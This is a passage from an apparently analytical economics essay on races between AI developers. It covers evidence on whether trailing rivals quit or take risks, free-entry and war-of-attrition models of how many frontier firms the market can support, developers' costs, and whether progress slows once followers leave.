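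*Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (Klein Teeselink and colleagues, 2023) found no such effect in Australian football, American football or rugby. In basketball, it found the effect only in men's professional games in the United States from the period that Berger and Pope had studied. But Pipke's *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning*, which used 546,628 professional games, found the effect in American games of the late 1960s and early 1970s and in leagues outside the United States. A one-point deficit seems to motivate some teams in some periods. But a team one point down at half-time is nearly level, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about a rival that is far behind.

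Online prediction contests are closer to research, because the competitors build something and can stop whenever they like. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 contests on the website Kaggle, which had on average 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. Teams could see a live public ranking, and the further a team was behind the best score, the more likely it was to stop. The chance that a submission would be the team's last rose by 2.8 percentage points for each additional standard deviation behind, a large effect given that only about 6 percent of submissions were a team's last.

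Among teams that scored in the top quarter, however, distance from the best score had almost no effect on quitting. When someone suddenly raised the best score, teams that would finish outside the top ten made about 4 percent fewer submissions, while those that would finish in the top ten made about 5 percent more. But a team that responds to a setback by working harder is more likely to finish in the top ten, so the comparison probably exaggerates how resilient strong teams are.

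Lemus and Marshall estimate that the public ranking raised the number of submissions by 21 percent on average, mostly because strong teams submitted more. They also ran 44 student contests, randomly choosing half to have a public ranking, and the ranking increased submissions there too. Hudja and colleagues found the opposite at Purdue, but their contests lasted only ten rounds. In their model, a ranking encourages effort if the contest is long enough for followers to respond to it.

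### What firms did

Firms in real technology races have not always given up when they fell behind. Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) found that, among makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988, firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to innovate. This fits the Purdue experiment better than the patent race of Kassab and Xie. But a comparison of active firms can miss the most discouraged ones, because they may have already left the industry.

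Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson's *Racing to Invest?* (1994) found little sign of a race in drug research. It used internal data on the research programmes of ten large pharmaceutical companies. Once the study allowed for new scientific opportunities that affected every company, a firm's spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending. Rivals' results were also positively correlated with a firm's own research productivity, which suggests that firms learned from each other's successes and so had less reason to treat them as defeats.

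The clearest evidence of discouragement among firms comes from *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (2009), in which Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied how established British firms responded when foreign companies opened new operations in their industry. Entry spurred the established firms to innovate in industries close to the technological frontier, but discouraged them in industries far behind it. They argue that a firm near the frontier can hold off a newcomer by improving its products, while one far behind expects to lose whatever it does.

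A later laboratory experiment by Aghion and other colleagues, summarised by Kassab and Xie, similarly found that stronger competition made level rivals invest more and trailing rivals invest less. But the British study measured distance by comparing whole industries with their American counterparts, so it doesn't show how a runner-up responds to the leader in its own market.

### Taking risks instead of giving up

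A trailing rival can also stay in the race but compete differently. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online each played a company racing against one other company. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize.

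Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback that would wipe out all the player's earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version.

The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The effect of falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step that player was ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen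 Unsafe against a Safe rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe rose slightly the further ahead they were.

An opponent's last move predicted a player's choice better than the player's position in the race did. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after seeing their opponent do so, which suggests that risky development can spread between competitors who are level, as well as from one who is behind.

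Two features of the design also make the result hard to apply to AI developers. Players could not leave the race, so the experiment can't show whether a trailing developer would rather cut corners than quit. And the setback could hit only a player who won or tied, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the higher immediate payment without facing any risk. Some trailing players may have chosen Unsafe for that reason rather than because they feared falling further behind.

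Other work also gives reason to expect trailing rivals to gamble. In Liu's model, the follower always gambles until it quits, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite several earlier experiments in which people took more risk when they were unlikely to win. The studies of athletes give less support. Brown found no sign that golfers played more riskily when Woods competed. Babington and colleagues found that lower-ranked racers in men's downhill skiing were five to eight percentage points more likely to finish when Maier took part, which is hard to reconcile with desperate risk-taking.

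### Does the size of the gap explain the differences?

The size of the gap explains some of the conflict between these studies. Rivals close behind rarely give up in any of them, and sometimes try harder than the leader. In Klein and Schmutzler's contest with a lasting lead, players were at least four times as likely to quit when the gap was large as when it was small. In Zizzo's study, followers matched the leaders unless they were far behind, and the Kaggle teams that quit because of the ranking were mostly weak.

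But the gap matters only if it carries over from one round to the next. In the Purdue experiment, a student who was far behind had the same chance of taking the lead with the next draw as one who was just behind. In Klein and Schmutzler's contests with a fresh start, the size of the first-stage gap did not affect effort in the second stage. In Kassab and Xie's race, the gap stayed until somebody spent money to close it. Trailing players in that race made less effort than the leaders, while trailing players in the Purdue experiment made more.

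This fits the theory that an AI developer's lead discourages rivals mainly when it carries over to the next generation of models. Whether a rival gives up also depends on its ability, not only on how far behind it is. The Kaggle results suggest that a few capable rivals may persist even while most of the field gives up, and a few are enough to keep a race going.

### Students, athletes and shareholders

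The laboratory results probably understate how readily a firm would leave an expensive race. In the experiments by Kassab and Xie, Hudja and colleagues, and Klein and Schmutzler, a player who did nothing in a round paid nothing. The experiments therefore leave out the fixed costs that give a trailing AI developer another reason to quit.

Students also seem to try harder because they enjoy winning. In Klein and Schmutzler's contests with a fresh start, average effort was 31.5 when the theory predicted 22.7, and economists usually attribute such excess effort to the pleasure of winning. Managers may feel that pleasure too, but shareholders should not want them to spend the company's money on it. Experience should also make firms less persistent than students, if firms learn as Kassab and Xie's trailing players did.

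Athletes have far more experience and play for serious money, but their behavior is poor evidence of whether trailing firms will drop out of a race. A golfer who has already travelled to a tournament saves very little by trying less hard. Researchers also see only the score, which depends on nerves and weather as well as effort. Studies of firms avoid these problems, but trailing firms differ from leaders in many ways besides their position.

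Firms can also respond in ways that the experiments ruled out. A trailing company can raise more money, hire a rival's researchers or merge with another trailing company. Most of these responses depend on investors, who may give up before the managers do. A developer with a profitable older business relies less on investors and can afford to keep competing from behind for longer.

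## How many firms can a race this expensive support?

Investors' patience with a trailing developer should depend partly on how many developers the market can support. Economists estimate that number with a free-entry calculation, which assumes that firms keep joining until the next one would lose money.

### Entry until the profit runs out

Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on the same product from N identical firms, and each firm chooses how much to sell. An extra sale slightly lowers the price of everything else a firm sells, so a firm with 1/N of the market adds only the price minus 1/N of the price to its revenue. The firm expands until this equals the cost of serving one more customer. It therefore keeps 1/N of its revenue after paying to serve its customers. Since its revenue is S/N, it has S/N² left for fixed costs.

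If competing costs each firm a fixed F a year, firms enter until each one's profit before that cost, S/N², falls to F. The number of firms is then √(S/F), rounded down. A $100 billion market with a fixed cost of $4 billion supports five firms, each earning exactly $4 billion before paying the fixed cost. A sixth firm would reduce that to $2.8 billion each, too little to cover the cost. If the fixed cost is $25 billion, the market supports only two firms.

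The number of firms grows with the square root of market size, so a market must be four times as large to hold twice as many firms. Each new firm takes customers from the others and lowers the price they all charge.

Price competition can be much fiercer than this. In what economists call Bertrand competition, firms undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of serving a customer. Two firms with identical products then have nothing left to cover their fixed costs, so a market of any size supports only one firm.

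### When a bigger market doesn't hold more firms

The entry formula assumes that technology fixes F, so a growing market has room for more firms. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) argues that in many industries firms choose much of F themselves. They spend on research or advertising to make customers prefer their product, and the reward for this spending grows with the market. Sutton calls these costs endogenous because competition determines them. If the market grows from $100 billion to $1,000 billion and F grows from $4 billion to $40 billion, there is still room for only five firms.

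A version of the best-of-three contest's rule can produce such a limit. Let R be the whole market's profit before research costs. A firm that spends x on research gets a share of R equal to x^r divided by the sum of every firm's x^r. The exponent r measures how strongly customers respond to a difference in quality, and it was 1 in the best-of-three contest. With N equal firms, each ends up spending rR(N − 1)/N² and receiving R/N. When r is above 1, the firms can break even only if N is at most r/(r − 1).

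That allows five firms when r is 1.25, three when it is 1.5 and two when it is 2. The size of the market does not change the limit. If R is $50 billion and r is 1.5, three firms spend about $17 billion each on research and break even. If R rises to $500 billion, they spend about $167 billion each, and a fourth firm would still make everyone lose money. There is no limit when r is 1 or less, because a firm with a small research budget always wins enough customers to cover it.

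Sutton tested his argument on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, large national markets could be much less concentrated than small ones. In industries with heavy advertising, a few firms held much of the market even in the largest countries.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that the market for AI models also tends towards concentration. A developer must pay for computing power, data and skilled researchers before it has any customers, and the cost per customer falls as it wins more. One general model can also write software, summarise documents and answer customers' questions, so a company that has paid for it can enter many markets cheaply. They worry that the market could tip, meaning that one firm's advantage could reinforce itself until that firm held nearly the whole market. They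 also worry about companies that own both the models and the resources that rival developers need.

But the market had been moving the other way when they wrote. Their September 2023 draft described one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, as far ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users compare two answers. Users had only a 55 percent chance of preferring the top model's answer to the second-ranked model's, and a 58 percent chance of preferring it to the fourth's. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

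Competition this fierce isn't strong evidence against their prediction. Korinek and Vipra noted that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers, and compared the market to Bertrand competition. Such prices left almost nothing for training, so investors had to pay for it. Many presumably did so to secure a place in a later, more profitable market, which may have room for fewer firms.

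### What a developer has to pay

Training a model is a surprisingly small part of the cost of competing at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

A formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts that figure into dollars by dividing the number of operations by how many a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. Denain and Wu assume a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second, runs at 15 to 35 percent of that speed and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations cost between about $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model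 by rewarding successful attempts at a task, uses chips less efficiently, so a run that relies heavily on it could cost several times more. By comparison, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

Most of the difference is the cost of finding out what to train. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share for final runs was higher at two much smaller Chinese developers, at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai.

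A developer can't take the lead with one very large training run either. In Kaplan's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better after initial training than the company's o3, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning.

Firms also have to pay for research staff and for finding and serving customers. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron reported OpenAI's costs from audited accounts that the Financial Times also verified.

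| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Cost of revenue, mainly serving customers | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Administration | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Research and development is the spending item closest to F in the entry formula. In 2025, $10.6 billion of the research budget went to Microsoft, and Zitron takes most of that to be the cost of training. The other $8.6 billion had to cover researchers' pay and any other suppliers. Sales and marketing, which grew fastest, includes advertising, the kind of spending Sutton studied.

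Spending has kept rising in 2026. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, puts OpenAI's research and development spending at $8.6 billion in the first quarter, almost four times its gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers). Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, both to train models and to run them for customers, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). This was more than half of its operating expenses.

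These costs are growing with the market, as Sutton's argument predicts, but more slowly. OpenAI's research and development spending fell from 2.1 times its revenue in 2024 to about 1.5 times in 2025, and stayed near that level in the first quarter of 2026. According to figures in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was nearly five times its level a year earlier, while its revenue was twelve times as high. If fixed costs keep growing more slowly than revenue, the market will have room for more developers. But Anthropic also said that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so it might have spent more on research if it could have got the chips.

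Cloud companies pay upfront for many of the chips and data centres. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. This spending is far more than one developer has to pay to compete. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, and many of them rent it.

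Renting computing spreads its cost over time, but developers still have to commit to the spending in advance. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic has signed purchases and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $447 billion due before the end of 2030. Renting for short periods avoids such commitments but costs more. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts, and gave this as a main reason for its return to an operating loss.

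A follower may be able to compete while spending less than the leader. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn this from the leader's publications and products, or from rumours, can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its video model, whose cost is especially uncertain. With only three companies to compare, it is hard to tell how much followers save.

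### Why the cost comes back

A drug company can earn money from a patent for years, but an AI model stays ahead for only a few months. Developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball wrote in June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Better models then appear, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. After those four months, a customer who doesn't need the latest model can get similar quality without paying the original developer.

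This loss reaches a developer's accounts through price cuts. In late July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one version of its GPT-5.6 model by 20 percent and another by 80 percent. 张 links the cuts to competition from open-weight models such as Kimi and DeepSeek, and to customers spending more carefully on AI.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) builds this loss of value into a model of the industry. Each improvement by a rival makes a firm's AI model less valuable, because what customers will pay for it depends on how it compares with the alternatives. The AI model itself doesn't wear out with use, as a machine does. In the paper's equation, training adds to a firm's stock of AI capability, K, which also shrinks at a rate δ that rises when rivals improve. Even the leader must therefore keep investing to stay where it is, which the paper calls the Red Queen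 effect.

The shorter a model's useful life, the fewer firms the market can support. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and the market is worth $100 billion a year. If the model lasts ten years, it costs $1 billion a year, ignoring interest, and the entry formula gives ten firms. If it lasts six months, it costs $20 billion a year and the formula gives two. This calculation overstates costs for a developer that can reuse its software, data and research findings in the next model.

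With current figures, the formula gives two or three firms. At the run rates Parekh reported in late November, Anthropic and OpenAI together sell about $150 billion a year. If each developer must spend about $34 billion a year, OpenAI's annualized research and development spending in the first quarter, the market can support two firms. If each needs only about $12 billion, the annualized cost of Anthropic's training, research and internal use in early 2026, it can support three. The true number may be higher, because the $150 billion excludes Google's and Meta's AI sales.

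OpenAI's gross margin also suggests a small number of firms. In the formula, gross profit is 1/N of a firm's revenue, where N is the number of firms, so it is half with two firms and a third with three. OpenAI's gross profit was about 43 percent of revenue in 2025 and 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026. One company's margin is weak evidence, though, because it also depends on the price of computing.

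At least four American companies and several in China are trying to stay at the front. For four firms to cover $34 billion a year each, the market would have to be worth $544 billion. It may grow that large. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Google and Meta can also pay for years of losses out of their advertising profits. If the market grows too slowly, at least one firm will have to leave.

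### Waiting for a rival to leave

Economists call this a war of attrition. Each firm loses money while both stay, and the one that lasts longer gets the market. Two classic treatments are *Exit* by Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff (1985) and *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1986).

Suppose two equal firms each pay c a year to stay in the race, and outlasting the other is worth V. If one firm were certain to leave next month, the other would wait, so in the equilibrium where both behave alike, neither can know when the other will leave. Each leaves at random, at a rate that makes its rival indifferent between staying and leaving. If the rival leaves at a rate of λ per year, staying one more day costs c/365 and brings an expected gain of λV/365. The two are equal when λ = c/V.

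If staying in the race costs each of two firms $20 billion a year and outlasting the other is worth $100 billion, each firm quits at a rate of 0.2 a year. Either might quit first, so the combined rate is 0.4 and the expected wait until one does is 2.5 years. By then the two firms have together lost $100 billion on average, as much as winning is worth. The chance that both are still in the race after five years is about 14 percent.

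A larger prize makes the wait longer. If outlasting the rival were worth $400 billion, the expected wait would be ten years. Investors who believe the last remaining developers will win an enormous prize can therefore keep too many developers in the race for a long time, even if nobody's chances improve.

The cost c includes only spending that a firm would avoid by leaving, so it excludes payments under Anthropic's non-cancellable cloud contracts. If half of the $20 billion in the example were owed anyway, staying would cost $10 billion a year and the expected wait would double to five years.

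The wait is shorter if firms can earn money after leaving the race. Suppose each firm could rent out its chips for $5 billion a year if it left, much as SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Staying would then cost $25 billion a year, including the lost rent, and the expected wait would fall to two years. The wait would be shorter still if the winner had to keep using its chips, because winning would also mean giving up the rent. But a company that knows it can rent out its chips risks less by joining, so a strong rental market can encourage entry as well as exit.

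### Who leaves first

When costs differ, the calculation with random exit implies that the firm with lower costs is more likely to leave first, which is hard to believe of real companies. Each firm's leaving rate has to make its rival indifferent between staying and leaving, so it depends on the rival's cost. If one firm loses $40 billion a year and the other $20 billion, the first leaves at a rate of 0.2 a year and the second at 0.4, so the second would leave first two times out of three.

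Ghemawat and Nalebuff avoid this result by studying a shrinking market. Eventually the market is too small for the larger firm to make a profit even alone, though the smaller firm alone still could. The smaller firm will certainly hold on as that point approaches, so the larger one has no reason to fight just before it. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, as in the ε-preemption race, so the larger firm leaves as soon as the two firms start losing money while sharing the market.

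The AI market is growing, but a developer can still run out of money. If everyone knows that one developer can fund its losses for three years and another for five, by the same reasoning the first leaves immediately. Developers may also run out sooner than they plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that a company buying computing years ahead could go bankrupt if its forecast of demand growth was off by one year (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

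Fudenberg and Tirole drop the assumption that each firm knows its rival's costs. In their model, firms with higher costs give up sooner, so the longer a rival stays, the more convinced a firm becomes that the rival's costs are low. The firm may therefore leave even when nothing visible has changed. This seems closer to the position of AI developers, who can't know how long Google's or Meta's shareholders will tolerate losses on AI.

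On current figures, Anthropic could wait more easily than OpenAI. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its operating loss for the first nine months was only $1.3 billion. According to CNA, OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. But some of that spending is meant to increase revenue, and OpenAI could cut it without leaving the race.

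### A slow shakeout

*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) combines entry and attrition in a single model. A new technology attracts many small firms with high costs. At random times, one of them finds a way to produce much more cheaply, or to make a much better product, and becomes large. As more firms become large, the remaining small ones earn less and have less chance of becoming large themselves. They leave at random, as in the war of attrition, so the shakeout is usually gradual. In the end only large firms remain.

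The long-run number of large firms depends on whether one more small firm would find it worth trying to join them. Take the $100 billion market with a fixed cost of $4 billion, which had room for five firms. Suppose a small firm must pay the $4 billion every year, sells nothing until it makes its discovery, and has a 10 percent chance of making it each year. If there are already three large firms, a fourth would earn $2.25 billion a year after fixed costs, which is worth $22.5 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of that each year is worth only $2.25 billion, less than the $4 billion a small firm would have to pay, so none tries and the industry stops at three. With only two large firms, the same chance would be worth about $7.1 billion a year, so small firms would still try.

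The shakeout is also faster when discoveries give firms a huge advantage over smaller rivals. Many firms enter early in the hope of winning most of the market, then leave quickly once a few have succeeded. If the advantage is small, firms gain little by waiting for a discovery, and the industry ends up about as concentrated as it began.

To see which case fits AI, Beraja and Buera used data on venture-funded companies in 155 US digital and AI industries. In each industry, they compared the size of a firm at the 90th percentile with that of a firm at the 10th. In the median industry, the larger firm was 40 times the size of the smaller. In American car making, the ratio was 33 when the number of manufacturers peaked after two decades of heavy entry. A shakeout then left the industry concentrated by around the Second World War. In almost all of the digital and AI industries, the number of active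 firms had peaked only recently.

Beraja and Buera conclude that governments can mostly wait to see whether these industries become too concentrated, then subsidise small firms if they do. In their model, the promise of later help also encourages firms to enter early, but only if they believe it. The industries they study include consumer payments and holiday rentals, though, and most of the companies in them don't train frontier models. The data therefore suggest that many AI businesses will face a shakeout, but don't show how many frontier developers will survive. The model also isn't evidence that today's largest developers will last, because Beraja and Buera consider only outcomes in which large firms never leave.

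## Does progress slow once the trailing firms have gone?

If a shakeout leaves one developer far ahead, further progress will depend largely on how much research that developer keeps doing. It could save money by doing less, since its customers would have no better alternative. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether leaders without close rivals do this.

### What a leader gains from a better product

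Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as its profit if it invests in research minus its profit if it doesn't. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year and a better product would earn $15 billion. The monopolist would gain $5 billion a year from inventing it, while an outsider who used it to take over the whole market would gain $15 billion. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect because much of what the monopolist earns from the new product only replaces what it earned from the old one.

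Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) showed that the threat of a challenger can reverse this. Suppose the monopolist would earn $15 billion a year if it got the new product. If an outsider got it instead, the outsider would earn $9 billion and the monopolist $3 billion, a smaller total because they would compete on price. Getting the product is therefore worth $12 billion a year to the monopolist but only $9 billion to the outsider. If the technology goes to whoever spends more, the monopolist will outspend the outsider and keep its market.

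*Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) reached the opposite conclusion by dropping the assumption that the higher spender always wins. In its model, research only makes a discovery likely to come sooner, and either firm may make it first. The monopolist earns its $10 billion until somebody succeeds, so speeding up its own research also ends those profits sooner. The challenger has no such profits to lose, so it invests more and wins more often than not. This result is clearest when the new product would make the old one worthless, because the monopolist then has no extra reason to keep the technology from a rival.

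Both situations occur in AI. A leader bidding for a start-up that already has a promising method is close to Gilbert and Newbery's case, since the highest bidder gets the method. A leader looking for a new method is closer to Reinganum's. But in both models the leader faces a challenger. If every rival had left and nobody could enter, the leader would be a monopolist and would gain only Arrow's $5 billion from the better product.

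### An industry whose leader rests

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) studies what happens to progress across an economy when leading firms do less research. Each industry in the model has two firms, and a trailing firm must catch up before it can take the lead. In the simplest version, a lead can't exceed one step, so the leader does no research until its rival catches up. A leader would behave in roughly the same way if each step were very large, because a firm one step ahead would already earn almost all the available profit.

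Suppose two level firms each innovate at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a trailing firm catches up at a rate of 0.25 a year. It takes an average of one year for one of the level firms to pull ahead. The other then takes an average of four years to catch up, which doesn't improve the best technology but restarts the contest that does. The best technology therefore improves by one step every five years, or 0.2 steps a year, and at any moment the firms are level in a fifth of industries.

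If discouragement cuts the catch-up rate to 0.05, the follower takes 20 years to catch up instead of four. The full cycle takes 21 years, and the best technology advances only about 0.048 steps a year. In general, if level firms innovate at rate x and followers catch up at rate c, the best technology advances at the rate 2xc/(2x + c). When c is small, this rate is close to c, because nearly all of the cycle is spent waiting for the follower to catch up.

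Followers can catch up by copying as well as through their own research, and copying has two opposite effects on progress. It makes a lead less valuable, so level firms do less research, but it also makes industries level more often. One example assumes that level firms earn nothing because they undercut each other, that the interest rate is zero, and that level firms innovate at a rate of 0.5 a year when copying is impossible. Solving the model's equations then gives progress of 0.17 steps a year without copying. If copying alone brings followers level at a rate of 0.5 a year, progress rises to 0.23 steps, even though each level firm innovates at less than half its former rate. If copying brings them level at a rate of 2 a year, progress falls to 0.12 steps.

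Fiercer price competition reduces what firms earn when they are level. Level firms therefore have more to gain by pulling ahead, but followers have less to gain by catching up, so they try less. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, therefore expected innovation to rise with competition at first and then fall. They found this pattern among 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation peaked where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5 percent of sales. The pattern persisted when they used privatisations, European trade reforms and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation hadn't caused.

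The British data also showed wider technology gaps between firms in the more competitive industries. This fits the model, in which intense competition between equally advanced firms produces a leader and a discouraged follower. But the study measured competition by profit margins, not by the number of firms, so it doesn't show what happens when a rival leaves.

### If the leader keeps working

The fall from 0.2 steps a year to 0.048 depends heavily on the assumption that leaders stop doing research. In their general model, Aghion, Harris and colleagues let leaders extend their lead by any number of steps, while a follower that succeeds still catches up at once. When steps are small, a leader does about as much research as a firm that is level with its rival, because each further step adds about as much profit as the last.

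The table shows how many steps the best technology advances per year if the leader in the example keeps working. As before, level firms innovate at a rate of 0.5 a year.

| Leader's rate of innovation | Followers catch up at 0.25 | Followers catch up at 0.05 | No follower left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

If the leader rests, progress falls by about three quarters when its followers are discouraged. If the leader works as hard as a firm level with its rival, progress falls by about an eighth when followers are discouraged and by a sixth when the follower leaves altogether. In Vickers's tug-of-war, a leader three stages ahead makes an eighth of the effort it made when level, which would put its rate at about 0.06, between the first two rows. How much progress slows after an exit therefore depends more on the leader's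 effort than on whether the last follower stays.

### Cheap borrowing and entrenched leaders

Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) argue in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* that very low interest rates can discourage research, because they encourage leaders more than followers. Low rates should otherwise encourage research, because they make future profits worth more today.

In their simplest example, two firms compete for a profit of 1 a year. When the firms are level, each gets half. A firm one step ahead gets all of it, and a second step makes that lead permanent without adding to the firm's annual profit. A permanent profit of 1 a year is worth 10 today at an interest rate of 10 percent and 100 at 1 percent, so a lower rate gives the leader much more reason to take the second step.

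The follower also wants a permanent lead, but it has to draw level first. It would then face a rival competing for the same enormous prize, and the cost of competing would use up much of what it could hope to win. In the example, an interest rate of 10 percent gives innovation rates of about 3.8 a year for the leader and 2.0 for the follower. At 1 percent, they are about 38 and 19. Both firms innovate faster at the lower interest rate, but the gap between their innovation rates grows about tenfold.

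In the full model, a lead can grow to any size but is never guaranteed to last. A follower that is far enough behind stops doing research. The leader continues for a while, to build a buffer against facing a close rival again, and then stops too. As interest rates fall, both firms keep doing research at wider gaps, but the range of gaps at which only the leader does research grows faster, so more industries end up with a follower that has stopped. In the limit, leaders innovate only fast enough to replace the advantage they lose as their knowledge spreads to followers.

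Liu and colleagues fitted the model to the US economy. Between 1984 and 2000, companies with good credit paid an average of 4.69 percent a year above inflation to borrow, and productivity grew by 1.10 percent a year. Between 2001 and 2016, the figures were 1.09 percent and 0.76 percent. In the fitted model, growth is fastest when the interest rate is about 4 percent. The model reproduces the slowdown closely, but because they chose its parameters to do so, the fit shows only that cheap borrowing could have caused the slowdown.

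Their result also requires that a follower can't leapfrog the leader. López-Salido, Goldberg and Chikis (2021), in *Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?*, relaxed this slightly by giving each successful follower a chance of closing the whole gap at once. A 5 percent chance was enough to remove almost all of the slowdown at low rates. They estimated the chance at about 28 percent from US data on prices, profits, research spending and patents. With that estimate in the model, cutting the rate at which people discount the future from 2 percent to 0.25 percent raised productivity growth from 1.03 to 1.19 percent a year.

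In *A Comment on "Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth"* (2023), the same three economists, Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido, found two errors in how Liu and colleagues had calculated the path from high to low rates. One was in the time scale, and the other left out part of productivity growth. Correcting them lengthened the initial boost to productivity growth from less than three months to about 20 years. The comment doesn't affect the underlying theory, but it makes the theory much less relevant to AI, because a slowdown that arrives after 20 years would come many generations of models too late to affect the present race.

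The argument about catching up matters more for AI developers. Patient investors have the same effect in these economic models as cheap borrowing, because both make distant profits count for more. Their patience would entrench a leader if rivals could advance only one small step at a time, but it would help the rivals if they could close a large gap with one good AI model. xAI's rapid rise to third place on a popular leaderboard suggests that large gaps can close quickly.

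### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, simulated how the market for personal computer processors would have developed if AMD had never existed. Intel, the leader, and AMD sold 95 percent of these processors, so without AMD, Intel would have had no serious rival. The simulation drew on estimates of how much buyers valued speed and how efficiently each company turned research into better chips, which they based on prices, quality, market shares and research spending from 1993 to 2004.

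The table compares the results with those of an imaginary planner who maximises the combined benefit to buyers and producers. Each step improves quality by about 20 percent.

| Who makes the chips | Average steps per quarter | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $1,672 million |
| Planner | 0.869 | $6,672 million |

Without its rival, Intel would have innovated 4.2 percent faster, while spending about twice as much on research as the two companies did together. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been 50 percent higher.

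Without AMD, Intel would still have kept innovating, because its old chips don't wear out. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases replaced an existing machine, so even a monopolist had to offer something better than what people already owned. Intel could also have charged more for each improvement. If enough first-time buyers had arrived every quarter, replacements would have mattered less, and Intel alone would have innovated more slowly than the two firms together. Competition would also have sped up innovation if buyers had cared much more about speed and less about price.

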